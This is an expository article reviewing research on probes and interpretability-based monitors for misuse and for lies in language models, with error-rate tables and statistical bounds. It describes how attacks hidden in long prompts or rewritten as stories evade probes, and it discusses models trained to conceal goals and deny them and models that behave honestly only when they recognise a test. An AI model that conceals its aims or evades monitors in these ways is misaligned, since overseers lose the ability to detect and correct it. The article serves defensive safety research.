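A monitor has to flag harmful text in any wording, language or length, without flagging harmless text. It can read a feature that is only a side effect of harmful requests just as well as one that affects the model's behaviour, as long as attackers can't avoid producing it. False alarms are a serious problem because almost all use is harmless. If 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 93 per cent of harmful sessions and flags 0.56 per cent of harmless ones would raise 93 correct alarms and about 5,600 false ones in a million sessions.

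An audit often has to support a negative conclusion, for instance that a model does not lie about its goals. A detector that finds nothing is evidence for this only if it would have caught such lies, so auditors need to know how many real cases it misses. They also need access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers had six days and could not query the main model involved.

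Steering needs a feature that affects the behaviour in the same direction in every context and changes little else. A direction whose effect reverses, as one did in Gemma after the conversation about chakras, would make the behaviour worse. Barez and colleagues propose a score for side effects, called specificity. If $s(S,B)$ is the effect on behaviour $B$ of intervening on components $S$, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|} ,$$

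where the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. An intervention that changes refusals by 6 points and four unrelated behaviours by 1 point each has a specificity of 0.6. The score can only reflect side effects on behaviours that researchers thought to include.

### The argument from robustness to safety

To get from a finding of robustness to a conclusion about safety, one needs three claims:

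- The feature kept its meaning and effect on the inputs that researchers tested.
- The inputs in deployment resemble those tests.
- The feature governs the behaviour that matters for safety.

The evidence that induction heads work across inputs is unusually good. In small models, researchers can derive the mechanism from the weights. They can also generate unlimited random test sequences with known correct answers, and removing the heads stops a model from copying such sequences. Even some failures, such as weaker matching in long texts, are predictable. But safety researchers are rarely worried about copying, and we could not use a complete account of how a model repeats a phrase to predict whether it will lie.

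Features for deception or factuality concern behaviour that matters for safety, but the evidence that they are robust is much weaker than for induction heads. Nobody has derived them from the weights, and a change of topic or speaker can reverse their readings. Test sets for deception are also hard to build, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.

Requests for harmful help are easier to work with because the harm is usually visible in the text and experts can label it. Probes for these requests also have the best record of any internal monitors in actual use.

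### Misuse probes in production

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. They tested the probes on attacks hidden in large amounts of code and on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table shows percentage error rates for four ways of combining the probe readings at individual tokens, and for a language model that reads the text.

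| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks in stories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention-weighted average | 10.0 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Attention in training, highest token in use | 8.4 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 44.0 |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6 | 3.0 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

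The simplest probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, caught most short attacks and almost no long ones. If the 100 tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1, the average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens but −0.9993 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, barely different from the −1 of a harmless prompt. Long prompts also dilute attention-weighted averages, just as long texts dilute an induction head's attention.

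Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but a long text has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off the monitor 59 per cent of the time. Kramár and colleagues settled on averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average. The token scores seem to have stayed reasonably reliable when the text length changed, and the main problem was how the simpler probes combined them.

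Changing how the probe combines readings did not stop disguised attacks from evading it. The selected probe still missed 42.5 per cent of the attacks hidden in stories, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Probes need very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model and had a similar overall error rate. When Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8 per cent of prompts with the least certain probe results, the error rate was lower than with either one alone, although the error bars were wide. Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini.

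Anthropic uses a similar arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The system refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic, compared with 0.38 per cent for an earlier version, and needed a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier. The probe does not have to be very precise, because a false alarm only sends the exchange to the stronger classifier.

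Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe with about 350,000 parameters on Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages in records of AI agents at work, while Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text, detected 72.7 per cent. With a dedicated extra processor, the probe slowed Beam's output by 0.6 per cent. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because the same automated procedure labelled its training data and the test data, and the scoring excluded passages that the procedure could not classify. Kimi K3 had no special training for the task.

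Alfano and colleagues tested a probe on different kinds of input while keeping its alarm threshold fixed. They had set the threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless agent records, and the probe flagged 5.4 per cent of new ones. It flagged 0.56 per cent of ordinary coding sessions, but 5.7 per cent of harmless questions about cybersecurity. The probe caught 78.7 per cent of isolated harmful requests, and language models did better when few false alarms were allowed. A probe's error rate therefore depends on the kind of input it is used on.

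The probe also did well on recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. If flagged attacks count as blocked, the probe cut the attack success rate from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But for 16 of 88 harmful behaviours, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so the test does not show how the probe would perform against someone searching for inputs that evade it.

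### Lie detectors on unfamiliar lies

*Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar and colleagues, collects lies and honest replies from open-weight models in several situations. Existing lie detectors did little better than chance in many of these situations, and did especially poorly when the transcript alone did not reveal the lie.

Goyal and colleagues used this collection to measure how well a probe for one kind of lie detects others. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B and three other models, using replies to true-or-false questions that the model had been told to answer honestly or deceptively. With the most data and access to the model's internals, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of the same kind of lie and 0.67 on other kinds (0.5 is chance). When the lie was a wrong answer given because the user had stated a harmful purpose, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored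 0.49 and 0.47.

Beyond about 560 training transcripts, probes with access to hidden layers kept improving on familiar lies but got worse on unfamiliar ones. On the lies about harmful purposes, a summary of the probabilities the model gave to its own words worked better than hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. In Llama, the probes' performance dropped least on the one unfamiliar kind of lie whose prompts can also contain such an instruction. Some of the decline may come from mistakes in the test, since *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports mislabelled examples in this part of the collection.

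von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for properties that earlier probes might have confused with truth. They had models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. A statement counted as a lie if it contradicted what the model says in its usual role as an assistant. In one version of the test, false answers followed the character's instructions and true answers followed ordinary ones, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. In the other version, both answers followed the character's instructions.

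They also built tests in which truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it. In the compliance test, for example, the user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. The table gives AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for three of the earlier probes and a new one.

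| Probe | Different instructions | Same instructions | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Trained on role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| Trained on paired chat replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near zero means the probe almost always ranked the false answer as more truthful. Reversing its output would correct the rankings on that test but make them wrong on the others. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests von Klinski and colleagues built. In most training data, true answers are also the ones that comply with instructions, so a probe can learn either property.

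The new probe's training data combined simple facts with questions whose instructions demanded the wrong answer. Its perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are unsurprising, because this training separated truth from both properties. Its success with the characters is more informative, because the training data contained none. But passing the known tests doesn't guarantee that a probe is reliable. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all the tests for confusion almost perfectly but scored 0.171 when both answers followed a character's instructions, so its output must have depended on some other property.

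*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* gives similar grounds for cautious optimism. Probes trained on a single dataset often failed to detect lies that flatter the user, but a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. So at least in Llama 3.3 70B, there is a direction that separates truth from falsehood in many settings, and varied training data helps to find it.

### Lies that come from training

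In most of these tests, a prompt gives the model a reason to lie. Safety researchers worry more about a model that has acquired an aim during training and conceals it. To imitate this, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to have a secret and deny it. One version assumes that the user is female and uses feminine forms when translating into French, but when asked, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender.

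Three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies that came from prompts. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing gives 0.5.) Their medians fell to 0.50 to 0.65 on models that had been trained to lie. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favors it because the researchers had used that same reasoning to verify that each model held the belief it denied.

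The same difficulty affects any test of a lie detector. Researchers need examples they know to be lies, so they can only use lies that another method has already exposed. A belief that leaves no readable trace never enters the test set, so the measured error rates may be too low.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors worked better on prompted lies in more capable models, so capability alone does not explain the failure. Cooney and colleagues also fixed an error in how the released code for a well-known deception probe set the threshold. The probe had reportedly caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with 1 per cent false alarms, but after the fix it caught 73.2 per cent.

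### SAE features on practical tasks

An SAE is trained without labelled examples, so one of its features might represent a danger more cleanly than a probe, which can pick up accidental patterns in its labelled data.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder (SAE) features could help detect harmful intent in prompts, and reported negative results in March 2025. Linear probes on the model's activations were almost perfect, even on prompts unlike the training data. Probes that used a small number of SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

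The task had plenty of labelled examples, which favours probes. An SAE might still be useful for finding a problem nobody has thought to label. But an SAE's features depend on the training run. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. In SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only about 30 per cent of features had a counterpart when the random seed changed.

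This instability matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose each SAE has an independent 30 per cent chance of containing a feature for a dangerous tendency. An auditor who trains three SAEs would miss the feature about 34 per cent of the time, even if they could recognise it perfectly.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

If a monitor fails with probability $p$ on each input, the probability that $n$ independent tests reveal no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that we cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this probability is 0.05:

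$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million tests. One of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and they report that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.12 per cent. (They used a slightly more cautious formula.)

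The calculation assumes independent tests. If the 10,000 inputs are 100 paraphrases of each of 100 prompts, and all paraphrases of a prompt succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent tests and the bound is about 3 per cent.

The formula also holds only if the tests resemble deployment. Suppose the tests contain only short attacks, but 1 per cent of real attacks come in very long prompts, and the monitor misses 99 per cent of those. It would then miss about 1 per cent of all attacks, more than thirty times the bound, even though it caught every attack in the tests. An attacker who learned about the weakness would use long prompts every time. The formula does not account for this, and running more short tests would not help.

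A model that recognises tests can undermine an audit even if the detector works perfectly. If the model behaves honestly whenever it recognises a test, a deception feature correctly stays inactive, and the auditors learn nothing about how the model behaves in other situations. For instance, if 10,000 tests reveal no deception, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate of deception is about 0.03 per cent. If the model recognised 90 per cent of those tests, only 1,000 are informative, and the bound rises to about 0.3 per cent. Auditors usually don't know how many tests the model recognised.

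Internal features may help with safety testing. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations associated with recognising tests, and the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. This is a good use of a feature because a change in behaviour reveals a problem that the original tests missed. If behaviour did not change, the result would be harder to interpret, since the suppression might have missed part of what the model uses to recognise a test.

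### Does the feature govern the behaviour?

A monitor can work by detecting a side effect, but showing that a model has no mechanism for deception requires much more evidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of an analysis that covers 30 per cent of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit, though one might exist in the other 70 per cent. A team might also examine the 1,000 SAE features whose labels seem most relevant to malice and overlook a feature with a harmless-sounding label that contributes to deception. This is a realistic concern because labels often mislead, as with the "reasoning" features that responded to a few words.

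Removing a mechanism does not guarantee that the behavior it supports will stop, because another part of the model may take over, as backup heads do for induction. A sparse autoencoder may also fail to find a feature that the model has, because it can reconstruct activations accurately while breaking them down differently from how the model uses them.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they examined, for example "no deception circuit among the 10 per cent of connections with the highest scores". They also propose judging every interpretability claim in five respects:

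- whether the importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
- how much of the behaviour the explanation covers
- whether the finding survives new random seeds, settings and paraphrases
- whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour
- whether the explanation helps people to predict or correct the model

The induction explanation meets most of these standards when the behaviour is copying random tokens. Lie probes have mainly been tested on detection, often with only a few kinds of lie, so their causal role remains open. The framework is demanding, and according to the paper that introduced it, researchers have yet to turn it into shared benchmarks. Even a careful explanation may not hold up. For small networks trained on group operations, a type of algebra, a second explanation replaced the first, and a third showed that both were incomplete.

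Steering vectors and monitors that rely on internal features can fail silently. A steering vector that stops working produces no error message, and a monitor that misses an attack gives the same output as one that has no attack to detect. Developers therefore have to keep measuring performance on live data and add safeguards that do not depend on the same feature.

### Carrying a finding to another model

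Developers release new models often, so a finding about one model is of limited use unless it helps researchers understand the next. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers first need to specify what it means for two models to have the same mechanism. Two mechanisms may perform the same function, emerge at a similar point in training, occupy a similar position, connect to other components in the same way, or correspond to the same region of weight space.

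According to Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, induction heads match across models in all of these respects except the last, on which Trott knows of no study. They may carry over so well because finding earlier occurrences of a token is a direct way to predict the next one.

Trott tested the approach on previous-token heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds. The heads appeared around step 1,000 in nearly all cases, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve over training time explained 95 per cent of the variation in the strongest head's attention to the previous token. The heads' positions in the network varied more. A researcher with a new Pythia model could therefore expect to find such a head and predict when it would form, but would still have to search for it. The experiment measured only where heads attend,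 in small models with the same training data.

There is much less evidence of correspondence between models for lie detectors. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate probe for each model, and the same method gave different results. With only the text of the reply, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma. One hidden layer gave nearly all the available benefit in most models, but Mistral's probe kept improving with more layers. Auditors who choose a detector, a layer and a threshold for one model therefore have to validate all three again for the next, which for deception requires new examples of verified lies.

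### How much to expect from interpretability

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an ambitious goal for interpretability, which he compared to a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He hoped that interpretability could reliably detect most such problems by 2027, and warned that AI might become very powerful before researchers understood it. If a capable model can behave well in every test people devise, looking inside it may be the only way to find out what it would do in other situations.

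Some evidence suggests that examining more than a model's outputs helps. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, it is unclear how much internal features contributed. Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools have not clearly improved how well AI agents investigate other models.

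Google DeepMind's team has argued for a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose a concrete safety problem, measure progress on a task that stands in for it, and use the simplest method that works, without waiting to understand the model fully. The Gemini probes fit this approach and show its appeal, because measuring their error rates let the team see that its first designs failed on long prompts and fix the problem. The approach depends on having a good stand-in task. Experts can write one for misuse, but concealed deception is harder to represent. Some of the best stand-ins available are the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, and nobody knows how closely they resemble a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

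Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors can provide useful evidence alongside other methods. A moderately accurate detector is enough for this, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. They think current methods are far from supporting claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with at least 95 per cent confidence.

Amodei's argument is a reason to invest in interpretability whether or not today's detectors are reliable. The danger that Barez and colleagues describe arises when a developer treats the promise of interpretability as an established result and releases a model because a detector found nothing. A lie detector used as the main evidence that a model is honest would have to be reliable on its own, whereas a misuse probe that passes doubtful cases to a second classifier does not.
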